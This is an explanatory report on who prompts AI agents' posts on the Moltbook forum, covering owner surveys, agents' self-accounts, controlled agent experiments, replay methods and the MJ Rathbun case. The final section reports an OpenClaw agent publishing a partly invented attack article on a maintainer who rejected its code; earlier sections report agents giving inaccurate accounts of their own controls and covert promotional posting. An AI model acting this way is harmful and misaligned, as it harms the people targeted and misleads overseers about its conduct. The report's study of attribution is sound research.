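The only public link between a Moltbook agent and a person is the X account that claimed the agent, which is shown on the agent's profile. About 97% of the agents in the study had a linked account, but when the researchers looked up 1,494 of the account names in August 2026, 213 no longer worked because the accounts had disappeared or changed names. Li had earlier counted 18,651 owner accounts on X and found that 30.9% had no followers. Some of those may be throwaway accounts, and others may belong to people who joined X only to claim an agent. Either way, a message to such an account is unlikely to get a reply, and someone running a hundred agents through false accounts would have little reason to answer.

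For the interviews, Lai and colleagues started from 2,525 regularly active agents with an identifiable owner and at least four weeks of usable data. They picked 50 whose writing was especially varied and distinctive and 50 that were more typical. Eleven owners completed interviews in July and August, by video or email.

The survey drew on 845 agents whose posts differed more than average from those of other agents. The team contacted 285 owners, nearly all by direct message on X, and received 53 valid responses, or 18.6%. Each owner answered questions about one named agent and its forum activity over the previous 30 days. The agents had to have been active in the spring or later, so the answers don't directly cover the famous posts of January and February.

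### What 53 owners reported

Fifty of the 53 owners (94%) had changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds had done so at least weekly. Just over half (52.8%) had supplied material of their own, 45.3% had given the agent a persona, and 71.7% had done at least one of the two.

The owners who had made a change also reported their most recent one. The paper's percentages imply that 14 of the 50 had altered what the agent stored, such as its context or memory, and another 14 had altered the model's settings, its tools or its sources of information. Changes to memory make attribution especially difficult, because someone reading the files later could easily mistake a line the owner added for a note the agent had written for itself.

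All of these are changes to standing instructions or background material, not owner nudges. The 1,494 agents whose account names the researchers looked up produced a median of 43 posts and comments a week, so an owner who adjusted the setup once a week would have made about one change for every 43 texts. That owner could influence the subject and tone of all 43 without requesting any of them. But the same owner could also have been sending requests by chat every evening.

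The survey can't settle who prompted the posts. Its appendix summarizes six groups of questions and describes none about drafting, approving or requesting posts. One of the ten "shaping practices" that owners could tick may have come close, but the appendix doesn't list them. Owners also reported how much of their agent's activity they had personally reviewed, and they rated how often it started topics without instruction. The paper gives no results for either question. Both would have been very useful here, the first because owners are poor witnesses to posts they haven't read.

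Lai and colleagues say owners influence posts through material, direction and constraints rather than through "direct control over individual posts". They base this on the interviews and on answers from the agents. This may well be true of most of these owners, but asking about setup will mostly produce answers about it. They acknowledge that Moltbook doesn't record whether owners draft or edit posts, and call direct authorship an unmeasured possibility.

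Owners also thought the forum influenced what their agents wrote. Of the 50 who answered a question about this, 34 said other agents' reactions had influenced their own agent quite a bit or a great deal. These are only the owners' impressions, but they agree with the evidence that agents pick up subjects from the feed.

### From a library card to a sales strategy

The interviewers came much closer to asking who prompted the posts when they said, "Walk me through the last few times your agent posted on Moltbook," and then asked what the owner had been doing at the time. The paper doesn't report the answers post by post. It mainly quotes owners on what they wanted from their agents and what they gave the agents, and the owners differed greatly on both.

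| Owner | What he gave the agent | What he wanted from it |
|---|---|---|
| E, a technology enthusiast | Long conversations about books, culture and his own life | "Something weird to happen" |
| C, an artist | Theology, sects, slug biology and an invented religion | Developments he had not planned |
| A, who works in IT | Food affordability as a subject, with finance added later | An agent that stood out |
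| D, a software engineer | Directives to oppose harmful content and discuss software localization | To see where it would go |
| K, a trader | A structured task of market analysis | Angles he had not considered |
| J, an AI entrepreneur | A promotional role for his professional platform | Reach and karma, without being flagged as spam |

Owner E came closest to leaving his agent alone. He described his approach as "Let's see what it wants when I'm not involved" and avoided giving it a narrow task. But he had also talked with it at length about books that had influenced him, which he called giving it "a library card". If the agent then posts about one of those books, the post is self-initiated in the terms used earlier, because E didn't ask for it or choose its subject that day. The subject still comes from him, though, so the post is much less independent than his description suggests.

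Owner C was surprised by themes he had "never explicitly told it" to take up. His surprise is decent evidence that he hadn't requested them, but weaker evidence that the agent invented them, because a model trained on a lot of writing about religion can draw on it for plenty to add to a made-up religion. C also said that if the posts became generic, he would probably change the starting material rather than individual posts. The paper includes few other remarks about how owners treat single posts.

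Owner J, at the other end of the range, "didn't really care too much about what it was saying" so long as his agent earned karma and nobody flagged it as spam. According to his agent, the strategy was to make other agents want to hire people for physical tasks, and to mention the product only when one of them asked how. Until then, the agent wrote about the gap between making plans and being able to carry them out. The post was an advertisement that left out the product, but a reader might take it for an AI's spontaneous reflection on its lack of a body. Li's search for promotional language would probably miss it too.

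J decided what those posts were for, but he didn't write them and may not have asked for any particular one. None of the four questions about a post quite covers that role, though the closest is what led the agent to post at all.

### Who is missing from the study

All eleven interviewees were men, and eight had backgrounds in technology. They volunteered to talk about their agents, several of them after the researchers told them that their agent's posts were unusually distinctive. That compliment could have encouraged those owners to emphasize originality, and perhaps to exaggerate their own contribution or the agent's independence. The interviewees also described habits from memory, sometimes months later.

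More seriously for attribution, the sample can't be used to estimate how often people post directly, because Lai and colleagues used the timing test described earlier partly to remove accounts that people operated by hand.

Of the 285 owners contacted, 232 didn't answer. If none of them had ever changed their agent's setup, the share among all 285 would be 18%, not 94%. If all of them had, it would be 99%. The true figure is probably well toward the upper end of that range, because these were long-running agents that somebody had kept paying for. But owners who tinker with their agents every week are presumably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about them, so 94% may be too high.

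There appears to be no other survey of Moltbook owners, and the three studies of OpenClaw users described here were not designed to find out who prompts forum posts. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, used a language model to sort 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw by what mattered to the writer. The writers' concerns clustered around conditions set before a run, such as cost, access and when the agent had to ask permission. *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition–Affect–Conation Framework* (2026) surveyed 436 users about their intention to use it, and *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes 45-minute sessions in which students tried it on prepared tasks.

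The most relevant comparison comes from people who build AI companions. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) reports interviews with ten women who had built or modified companion agents, nine of whom described the agent as a romantic partner. One woman had set her agent to wake on a schedule. She had once mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school, and after a scheduled wake-up the agent searched the school's website. She said that "waking him up was programmed" but that what he did next was "something he decided at that moment".

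Her account distinguishes what triggered the agent from what determined its topic, and it is accurate on both, since she had requested neither the search nor the topic. It also helps interpret other owners' statements. An owner who says "it did that by itself" often means "I didn't ask for that," and may not be denying that a timer exists or that the idea came from an old conversation.

Two other interviews show how hard it can be to separate an owner's influence from the agent's. One woman deleted much of her system prompt because the agent had complained that it was too controlling, so the agent had influenced which of her instructions remained. Another had her agent delete and revise a forum post because it revealed her occupation. She evidently hadn't wanted the disclosure, which supports the earlier suspicion that leaked details are poor evidence that an owner requested a post. The revision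 also means that a post's current text may reflect an owner's objection to an earlier version.

Feng and colleagues also inspected the code of twelve agent projects and found that OpenClaw has an optional "dreaming" job that consolidates recently recalled material into a lasting memory file without notifying the user. An owner whose agent runs that job could honestly deny knowing about a memory that led to a post.

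### Six agents answer the same questions

At the end of each interview, Lai and colleagues gave the owner four questions to put to his agent. One was how the agent's human shaped its posts and what the agent decided on its own. The researchers asked each owner to return the answers unedited, and six did.

The agent of owner H, a business leader in construction, gave one of the most specific answers. It wrote that it could not post replies on Moltbook or X "without his approval", and that this approval made its agency possible. H told the researchers that the system he had built had no approval step. The agent posted and replied automatically every three hours.

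The agent's mistake probably came from its personality file, which, it wrote, gave H the final decision in all matters. A model with that sentence in its input, asked how its owner controls its posts, could easily infer an approval step, and the file would not have shown that nobody had built one. The agent exaggerated its owner's control, whereas people usually worry that an agent will exaggerate its independence. Without H's correction, a researcher would probably have believed the claim because it seems to go against the agent's interest.

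The paper prints H's correction as a note and describes no check of the other five answers against settings or logs, though some of them need one. K's agent wrote that most of its drafts never appear because code "silently" blocks any that break the rules. If the blocking is silent, the agent can't know how often it happens unless K has told it or it can read the records. E's agent wrote that it posts only when it has something to say, "not on a schedule". But a language model does nothing between runs, so it can't wait until it has something to say. A timer could start it and it could usually decline to post, which might look the same on the forum and would fit E's account of leaving it alone.

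J's agent was open about the sales strategy and credited J with it. But it described the philosophy behind the posts as its own "conviction" and said J had hired it because it believed in that philosophy. Whether or not models have convictions, this philosophy was also the message J needed the agent to spread.

Several answers are also very similar. The agents of E, H, I and K all described staying silent when they had nothing worthwhile to post as their own choice. These four agents may be unusually restrained, or any model might write this about itself when asked what makes its posts different. The answers also closely resemble Moltbook's instruction from March not to post "just because it's been a while", which agents following the forum's checklist would have read many times.

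Lai and colleagues treat the answers as supplementary and warn that they show how owners configured their agents to describe the relationship. The wording of the question also matters, because "what do you decide on your own?" presupposes that the agent decides something. The person asking was also the agent's owner.

### Why a model's account of its own causes is weak evidence

If an owner asks an agent on Friday why it posted something on Tuesday, a new run of the model produces the answer. Its input includes the question, the recent conversation, the personality file and whatever the agent saved to memory. Unless the agent looks up Tuesday's session log, the input may contain nothing about what started the earlier run or what the model had read before posting. The model will usually answer anyway, using the material it has.

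The problem remains even if the owner asks for an explanation immediately. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation in a separate computation, which takes the finished answer as input. This computation may not use whatever led to the answer, and could instead work backward from the answer to a plausible reason. If an explanation leaves out a known cause, the transcript can't show whether the model failed to use that cause when explaining itself or used it without mentioning it.

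Models also seem to know little that is specific to themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behavior with what they did. A model's answers about itself predicted its behavior with a score of 0.24, while other models' answers about themselves predicted it better, at 0.35. Newer and larger models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. This makes it more likely that the four agents' shared preference for silence reflects a general idea of how a thoughtful agent behaves.

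A model may also adapt its explanation to please the person asking. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) lists this tendency among the reasons to doubt that such explanations are faithful. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify which text a teenager had written, then explained their choices after learning the correct answer. They blamed the text or the setup for their errors in only 4 of 603 sessions. An owner who asks "Why did you post that about me?" can therefore expect the agent to admit fault readily, whether or not the fault it names had anything to do with the post.

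However, a model's explanations do contain some information about how it makes decisions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one set of models predicted what another would do, with and without seeing its explanations. The explanations helped in every case, and those from the best models corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. An explanation would therefore help an owner who wanted to know whether the agent would post something similar again.

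Whether anyone asked for a post is a fact about the model's input, not about how the model makes decisions, and the session log records it. An agent with access to the log can quote the owner's message and give its time, and anyone else with the log can check the quotation. The agent's answer is then as reliable as the log. Finding out which part of the input led to the post requires a controlled replay, and the agent's opinion can't substitute for one.

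### Agents that resemble their owners

Luo and colleagues compared agents' posts with their owners' tweets rather than relying on anyone's account. On 37 of the 43 features they measured, owners who scored high tended to have agents who also scored high.

The resemblance is real but faint. The correlations for those 37 features run from 0.020 to 0.174, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, with a median of 0.068. The strongest was for the use of capital letters, followed by talk of cryptocurrency (0.166) and the share of negative language (0.153). Joy and internet slang showed no detectable link. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.17 means that an owner who is above the median on some trait has an agent above the median about 56% of the time, where chance alone would give 50%. At 0.068, the figure is 52%. (These percentages are this report's calculation and assume bell-shaped distributions.)

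A separate comparison of the texts' overall meaning gave an average similarity of 0.288 for true pairs and 0.205 for random ones, so the resemblance goes beyond a general interest in AI on Moltbook and this part of Twitter. The underlying resemblance may be stronger than the correlations suggest, because the samples were tiny. Half of the agents had written no more than two posts, and the researchers collected at most ten tweets per owner.

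It is harder to say what a correlation of this size means, because that depends on how high it would be if owners had typed all the posts themselves. Luo and colleagues give 0.10 to 0.15 as the consistency of one person's style across two platforms, but the work they cite for this is about how speakers in a dialogue adapt to each other's style. If the benchmark is still about right, some agents' features match their owners' roughly as well as an owner's writing on two platforms would match, which is also what direct posting by owners would produce. The correlations remained when the researchers removed accounts whose timing suggested that a person was typing, but those timing rules have the weaknesses already described.

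The direction of influence is also less certain than the paper claims. It states that the owners' tweets all came before their agents joined Moltbook, which would rule out influence from agent to owner. But according to its description of the data, the team collected each owner's latest tweets on February 7, up to ten days after the agents had started posting, and did not exclude recent ones. If an owner spent that week tweeting about the agent or quoting its posts, those tweets would have come to resemble the agent's posts.

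Most of the resemblance probably comes from the owner's influence on the agent, which can occur even when the owner does nothing to prompt the post. Suppose an owner types in lower case and uses OpenClaw to follow cryptocurrency prices. At lunch he complains to the agent about transaction fees. His complaint and a morning's worth of price reports are still in the model's input when the agent next visits the forum, and it writes a slightly sour post about fees. The owner has not mentioned Moltbook to the agent since he installed it, yet the post matches his tweets in subject, mood and perhaps capitalization.

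A personality file could have the same effect. The resemblance among agents with no public bio doesn't rule this out, because a bio is a poor guide to an agent's instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their bio, though this is partly because Moltbook tends to send posts to "general".

Luo and colleagues also reason that owners who set each trait separately would not produce agents that resemble them in several ways at once. But one line such as "write the way I do" would, and the researchers concede that they can't rule out a single comprehensive set of instructions. They favor everyday conversation between owner and agent as the explanation, but describe this as a matter of "consistency, not proof".

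## Experiments with agents whose instructions are known

Luo and colleagues had to infer owners' influence by comparing posts with tweets, because they couldn't see what the owners had written to their agents. Researchers who set up their own agents know every instruction, which is why Li recommended controlled experiments.

### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), Wilson, Dang and colleagues at Columbia University ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on the live forum for a week. A scheduled job started each agent every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions per agent. One agent kept OpenClaw's default files and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the other twelve, four had a different personality file, four ran on a different language model, and four had different operating rules.

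The default agent and the four with new personalities received the same prompt every time: "Check your Moltbook heartbeat and engage per your SOUL.md personality." They then followed a seven-step checklist that all thirteen agents shared. It required them to answer comments on their own posts, read the 25 newest posts and comment on those that interested them. The step for writing a new post applied only "if inspired".

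Every post therefore had a known standing instruction behind it and no request from an owner. The model still decided whether to post and, within the limits of its files, what to write about. Some sessions ran into rate limits or server trouble, and the researchers restarted them by hand without changing the agents' instructions.

The results combine posts and comments:

| Agent | Difference from the default agent | Average words | Questions per 100 sentences | Submolts used |
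|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | None | 91.9 | 7.8 | 8 |
| Oracle | Personality: cryptic, rarely speaks | 9.3 | 0 | 5 |
| Mirror | Personality: adopts other agents' tone | 84.3 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Contrarian | Personality: argues against consensus | 122.1 | 23.4 | 7 |
| Explainer | Personality: explains everything in full | 261.5 | 6.2 | 9 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 95.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144.5 | 2.6 | 6 |
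| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 190.9 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model | 215.9 | 2.1 | 5 |

Some of these numbers follow almost directly from the personality files. Oracle's includes the line "One precise sentence beats a paragraph" and bans questions, while Explainer's calls for headers or numbered steps in long answers, so it is no surprise that the agents complied. But the researchers wrote each file once, before the week began, and it influenced the length and tone of everything the agent published afterward without further nudging.

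Differences between models make those traits harder to interpret on an unknown account. GPT 5.4 asked no questions, like Oracle, although nothing in its files forbade them. Claude Opus 4.7, with the default personality, wrote posts more than twice as long as the default agent's and nearly as long as Explainer's. A reader who saw long, patient posts couldn't tell whether the owner had asked for that style or had just picked a wordy model.

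The comparison between Gemini and the other models doesn't fully isolate the effect of the model, because the prompts also differed. The four agents running other models had instructions to "engage with the platform" that didn't mention personality.

### What the Columbia study leaves open

Each condition had only one agent, which matters most for the less obvious results. An agent called Ghost was told not to join new submolts "without careful consideration" and not to keep memories. It used eleven submolts, more than any other agent. Wilson and colleagues suggest that without memory it never formed the habit of returning to the same places. But Drifter, which was also told not to keep memories, used only five. Either result could be chance, and finding out would require running several agents with each set of instructions.

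The 400 sessions don't make up for this, because each agent kept one long OpenClaw session from run to run. A subject from Monday could still be in its input on Thursday. Ghost and Drifter may therefore also have remembered more than intended. The paper reproduces an exchange about memory between the Sonnet and GPT agents, so the agents weren't isolated from one another either.

Every agent was instructed to engage, so the study can't show how often an agent would post if nothing told it to. Such posts may be rare, because OpenClaw's default operating rules, which the paper reprints from an April version, list "public posts" among the things an agent should ask about first. The scheduled prompt and the checklist evidently outweighed that rule. In the invented memory clean-up, no forum visit was due, so the rule would have had less to compete with. To post entirely on its own initiative, an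 agent with those default rules would have to disregard one of them, which models sometimes do.

There was also no group of agents whose owners sent nudges. Such a group would have provided the posts of known origin that the text and timing methods lack. The data could still test half of Li's method, because Wilson and colleagues saved the time of every post and know that no owner was asking for posts. Calculating the CoV for these agents would show how many the method wrongly counts as human-influenced, but the paper's analyses cover only length, style and choice of submolt.

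Outsiders can't repeat the comparison with agents' public profiles in place of their private files. In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) tried to predict which submolts Moltbook agents would join next. A list of the ten submolts that best matched an agent's profile description contained a correct one for 0.4% of agents, compared with 4.4% for a list of the ten most popular submolts. The typical description is only 33 characters long and more than a third of active agents have none, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of personality files.

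Moltbook could run the missing comparison on a much larger scale by sending a random half of the agents a checklist without the step for writing posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues had only before-and-after figures for the whole forum, and Moltbook made some changes at the same time. On February 25, for example, it introduced its math puzzles and relaxed its advice on following other agents, and the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%.

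### Asking an agent to join in

In a much simpler test during the forum's first days, the blogger Scott Alexander asked his own agent, a copy of Claude, to participate. He reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* that its comments were "pretty similar to all the others", and concludes that the forum's content is "not trivially made-up".

The test supports that conclusion, since it shows that a model can write such comments without a person dictating them. But it involved only one agent and only comments, and Alexander judged the similarity himself. More importantly, the agent commented at Alexander's request, so its comments can't show that other agents wrote theirs without a request from their owners.

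Alexander expects owners' prompts to range from "Post about whatever you want" to finished text for the agent to publish, and he warns that a human might have initiated any particularly interesting post. But he argues that owners can't have dictated everything, because too many comments appeared too quickly.

Alexander later asked the agent whether its comments were genuine. It replied that it had connected another agent's post, about the gap between sessions, with the files it was debugging for him. If that is accurate, Alexander's request caused the agent to take part, the other agent's post supplied the comment's theme, and Alexander's project supplied the example.

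### Agents left without a task

Some researchers have given agents no particular task. Before OpenClaw existed, Szeider (2025, *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*) ran six models three times each with the message "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each run lasted ten cycles. After every response, the software restarted the model and gave it its notes from the previous cycle.

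In seven of the 18 runs, the agent invented a project and worked on it. In four it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in the other seven it philosophized about its own nature. What the agent did depended heavily on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 built projects in all six of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 philosophized in all three of its own.

Posts about machine consciousness therefore don't require an owner interested in the subject, or even other agents discussing it on a forum. The choice of model may be enough to produce them. But the prompt wasn't neutral, because it included the statement "You exist in cycles", which is likely to encourage reflection on interrupted existence. An operator also answered the agents' questions. One Opus agent asked about the "win condition" of their conversation, learned that the operator was mortal, and then wrote about how finitude creates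 meaning.

A much larger trial produced far less activity. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models access to the files of imaginary public services, such as a city's budget proposals, with prompts like "Do what you want." In 80.3% of 1,800 runs, the agent wrote no file before it reached the turn or time limit. It usually read the files, often more than once. In 32.4% of runs, it said at some point that it needed an instruction. When the prompt asked for a short summary, the agent produced something in 86.0% of runs.

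The two trials differ too much to compare directly. Szeider used the leading models of 2025 and told them that they "must proactively choose what to explore". Kozachek and Srivastava used mostly smaller or older models and counted only what the agents did with files. The share of their runs that produced a file or a self-chosen task also varied widely by model. It was zero for Gemma 3 12B and 90% for Apertus 8B, though much of what Apertus wrote was filler.

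Kozachek and Srivastava kept the files fixed because new messages keep arriving in a live setting, and researchers then can't tell from a record of the agent's behavior whether the model sets its own direction or reacts to events. The same problem arises on Moltbook, where every new post in the feed is such an event.

An agent can choose the subject of its work and still be acting on a person's request. In the AI Village, run by AI Digest, several agents work together in public for months. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) records the organizer's announcement that he would set no goal that week and that each agent should choose one. The agents' choices ranged from generative art to news digests. AI Digest repeated the exercise in December, with the added condition that the goal be entirely new.

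In the trial most like everyday use of OpenClaw, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (*OpenLife*, 2026) ran six modified OpenClaw agents for about twelve weeks with internet access and no assigned task. They counted each of about 10,500 messages the agents sent on the chat service Discord as a reaction if anyone had written in the preceding 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise.

At first the agents mostly reacted. In late April Masumori and colleagues removed some of OpenClaw's default text, including a description of the agent as a personal assistant and the sentence "You have no independent goals". The new text described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". Spontaneous messages then rose steeply. The researchers changed other things during the same period and accept that they can't isolate the effect of the new wording. If the wording was responsible, the owners made their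 agents more spontaneous by rewriting their standing instructions.

The 15-minute rule is also rough. A reply that takes the agent 20 minutes counts as spontaneous, and so does a message about something a person mentioned that morning. One agent, sami, built a small game largely because a stranger had asked for one in a forum comment. Nobody on the team had assigned it, so an investigator who checked only the owner's messages would have found no request and might have credited the idea to the agent.

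### Rerunning a single post

Trials with new agents show how instructions tend to affect posts, but not what caused a particular post. To test that, an investigator can do a controlled replay, rerunning the agent with one input removed, as in the log example.

The investigator first needs a copy of everything the model had when it began the run, including the session log, the personality and memory files, the checklist, the forum posts it fetched, and the model's exact version and settings. The investigator then reruns the agent many times with nothing removed to learn how often it writes a post like the one in question. Next, the investigator repeats the runs without the owner's message, and then with the message restored but the standing instruction removed.

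In another version of the deleted-note example, the owner had sent a message an hour earlier saying "people would enjoy hearing how you forget things". The investigator counts every run that leads to a post about losing or deleting memories. All the numbers are invented.

| Owner's message | Moltbook's standing instructions | Runs with a post on the theme |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 61 of 100 |
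| Removed | Kept | 3 of 100 |
| Kept | Removed | 5 of 100 |
| Removed | Removed | 0 of 100 |

With the message, the theme appears in 61 runs. Without it, 3 runs in 100 produce the theme anyway, so about 3 of the 61 posts would have appeared regardless and 58 would not:

share due to the message = (61 − 3) ÷ 61 ≈ 0.95

About 95% of such posts are therefore attributable to the owner's message. With only 100 runs per row, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 85% to 98%.

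The calculation assumes that the two sets of runs differ only in the message, so the investigator must also delete the agent's reply to it. A leftover "Good idea, I'll write something tonight" would have much the same effect as the message. The calculation also assumes that the saved starting point is complete, that the model behaves as it did at the time, and that the message never stops the agent from writing a post it would otherwise have written. If the last assumption is wrong, the true share is higher than 95%, because fewer than 3 of the 61 posts would have appeared anyway.

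The answer also depends on whether the investigator counts only posts on this subject or all of the agent's posts. Suppose the agent writes a post on any subject in 70 runs with the owner's message and 40 without it. Then only 43% of its posts would be attributable to the message, even though nearly all of its posts on this subject would be.

A model rarely produces the same sentences twice, so counting exact wording is a poor way to measure its behavior. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes comparing the meaning of an agent's actions under different conditions instead of the individual words, and includes a test on generated Reddit comments. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) addresses the stricter question of what the agent in a single episode would have reported "under the same conditions" if the user's prompt had been different.

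In the example, removing Moltbook's standing instructions gives a share of (61 − 5) ÷ 61, or 92%. That share and the message's 95% add up to 187%. The total exceeds 100% because most of these posts needed both the message and the instructions, so removing either one prevents them.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) deals with the same problem for the steps within a run. Its software reruns an agent from a chosen step and compares how often a bad outcome follows. When two steps jointly cause a failure, it divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, which is the average of what each step adds across every order in which the steps could be introduced. If the same method is applied to the table, the message adds 5 posts when it comes first and 58 when it comes second, an average of 31.5. The standing instructions add 3 when they come first and 56 when they come second, an average of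 29.5, so the two averages add up to the full 61.

A nearly equal split is correct as a calculation, but it may not settle an argument about who prompted the post. Every agent that installed Moltbook's skill had the standing instructions, but only this one had the message, so someone who wants to know why this agent wrote about forgetting when others didn't will care mainly about the message.

### Why nobody has done it

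Nobody appears to have published a controlled replay of a real Moltbook post. Shah tested the software on artificial cases with known answers, where it correctly identified the decisive step, but left tests on real tools with outside effects to others. Publishing a post is an outside effect, so an investigator would need a private copy of the forum, like the one Zhang and colleagues built for their work on false memories.

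Giving another model the log and asking it what caused the post would be a shortcut, but it may be unreliable. Shah cites a benchmark on which the best such method correctly identified the step responsible for a failure only about 14% of the time.

Replays also need many runs, because one rerun that doesn't produce the post proves very little. Shah notes that models on a provider's servers can give different answers to the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), thirteen agents started from identical states on a simulated island and took up a variety of activities over 30 hours.

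This is a particular problem for the posts people most want to explain, which became famous because they were strange. Suppose an agent writes a certain manifesto once in 1,000 runs with every input in place. There would be about a 90% chance that 100 reruns produced no manifesto, and the investigator would then have nothing to compare.

The original model may no longer be available. Kozachek and Srivastava lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 before their last set of runs and used Sonnet 4.5 instead. Sonnet 4.5 contradicted the scenario's records in 35% of those runs, compared with 13.3% for Sonnet 4 in earlier runs with vaguer prompts. The other nine models behaved almost the same with both kinds of prompt, so most of the difference probably comes from the change of model. Replaying a January post on a newer model could likewise produce behavior that the original model would not have shown. Owners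 who ran an open model on their own computers and kept the model file don't have this problem.

The feed will have changed too. If the replayed agent fetches today's posts, it may find nothing to react to, or something quite different. An investigator would need the posts the agent originally fetched, which are in the session log if it still exists. Public archives have the text of most posts, but may not show which 25 the agent received. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied how ideas spread between agents and found that agents with no existing task or identity adopted them more easily, while a brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune.

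Removing an instruction completely can also be hard. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that OpenClaw includes the heartbeat checklist in the model's input on every turn, not only when the timer fires. An investigator who removed the timer's prompt but kept the checklist would therefore leave Moltbook's invitation in the model's input.

Memory is the worst obstacle of this kind. If the agent had already saved "my human wants posts about forgetting", deleting the owner's message would still leave the request in the agent's memory. The theme might then appear in 50 of 100 runs without the message, and the investigator would attribute only 18% of the posts to the owner, who had in fact prompted nearly all of them. To avoid this, the investigator would have to start the replay from a copy of the memory made before the owner first raised the subject. If that was weeks earlier, the replay would also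 have to recreate everything the agent did and read in between.

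## The MJ Rathbun case: tracing one hostile post to its owner

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. The article appeared on the agent's own blog, not on a forum, but it raises the same question of who prompted it, with far more evidence available. The agent did most of its work on GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code, and GitHub keeps a public record of what each account does. The owner also came forward and published the agent's personality file.

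The programmer was Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He described the case in four blog posts as the evidence came in. The first was The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The other three add subtitles to that title: *More Things Have Happened*, *Forensics and More Fallout* and *The Operator Came Forward*.

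### The rejected code and the article

Matplotlib requires every contribution to involve a person who understands the code. MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement for a task labeled "Good first issue", and Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was meant for human contributors. Shambaugh later explained that he had spent longer describing the task than it would have taken him to do it, because he wanted a beginner to learn from it. The maintainers eventually decided that the improvement wasn't worth making.

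The agent's article ran to about 1,100 words. It accused Shambaugh of prejudice against AI, of fearing for his own value as a programmer, and of protecting his "little fiefdom". It also presented some invented details as facts.

In a second article, *Two Hours of War*, Rathbun (2026) listed the commands it had used to "research the target" and complained that Shambaugh's own 25% speed improvement had been accepted while its 36% improvement had not. The agent had then published the first article and linked to it under the rejected proposal, but it got the address wrong and had to post the link again. It also planned to watch whether "Scott responds or doubles down".

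According to the agent, all this took two hours from when it submitted the code. Longterm Wiki puts the gap between the rejection and the article at 30 to 40 minutes, but no other source confirms this. A person could hardly have researched and written the article by hand in that time, but could easily have read a notification and sent the agent a ten-word request. The agent's account mentions neither a request nor a timer.

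In his first post, on February 12, Shambaugh wrote that "more than likely" no human had told the AI to do this, because people tend to leave OpenClaw agents unattended. That is true of many agents, but it is weak evidence about this one. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) noted the same day that the account's profile had a suspicious number of crustacean emoji, OpenClaw's trademark. The emoji help identify the software, but not who wanted the article.

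Shambaugh also argued that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an article if someone asked for one through their websites. A reader called ag replied that the owner would have asked for an emotional response to discrimination rather than a hit piece, and that a model would probably write one without objecting. The lack of a refusal is therefore poor evidence about whether the owner asked for the post.

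### Fifty-nine hours of activity

With help from a reader, Shambaugh then compiled the agent's GitHub activity. The Shamblog reports that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the article eight hours in. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

The record is good evidence that no person was doing all the work by hand. But the owner could have sent a request in a few seconds, and the record would look the same. Shambaugh later accepted this possibility, telling Weiss in an interview for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that someone could have been steering the agent part of the time, but not all of it.

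The start and end of the stretch also need explaining, because an agent that runs on scheduled jobs has no obvious reason to start on a Tuesday and stop on a Friday. The owner may have started and stopped it, or it may have stopped because the machine crashed or the credit for the model ran out. If the owner started a session on Tuesday evening, the instructions the owner gave it then would be well worth seeing.

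Shambaugh also tried analyzing the agent's activity by time of day, but found that the results probably reflected when Americans were awake, since the agent was often responding to other people. Luo and colleagues' test for a nightly silence could give wrong results for the same reason.

Before anyone had claimed the agent, it wrote in a comment that its owner had told it, only after the matplotlib incident, to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". It also gave its own account name as the name of whoever had deployed it. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against relying on it.

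### The owner comes forward

Six days after the article appeared, the owner posted an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. The Shamblog quotes it. The owner described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the owner switched it between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did.

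The owner had told the agent to set up scheduled jobs for almost everything, including checking GitHub for mentions, submitting code and responding to issues. The agent also had instructions to blog often about its work and its dealings on GitHub, so that the owner could read the blog instead of receiving messages. The owner's messages were short, such as "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment or mention, the owner usually replied "you respond, dont ask me".

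The owner denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reading the article before it went up. The owner also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably leaving out a "not". The owner says they replied only "you should act more professional" when the agent reported criticism of what it had done.

The agent had quoted different guidance in its comment. It may have been paraphrasing or making things up, or the owner may have sent more messages than the statement mentions.

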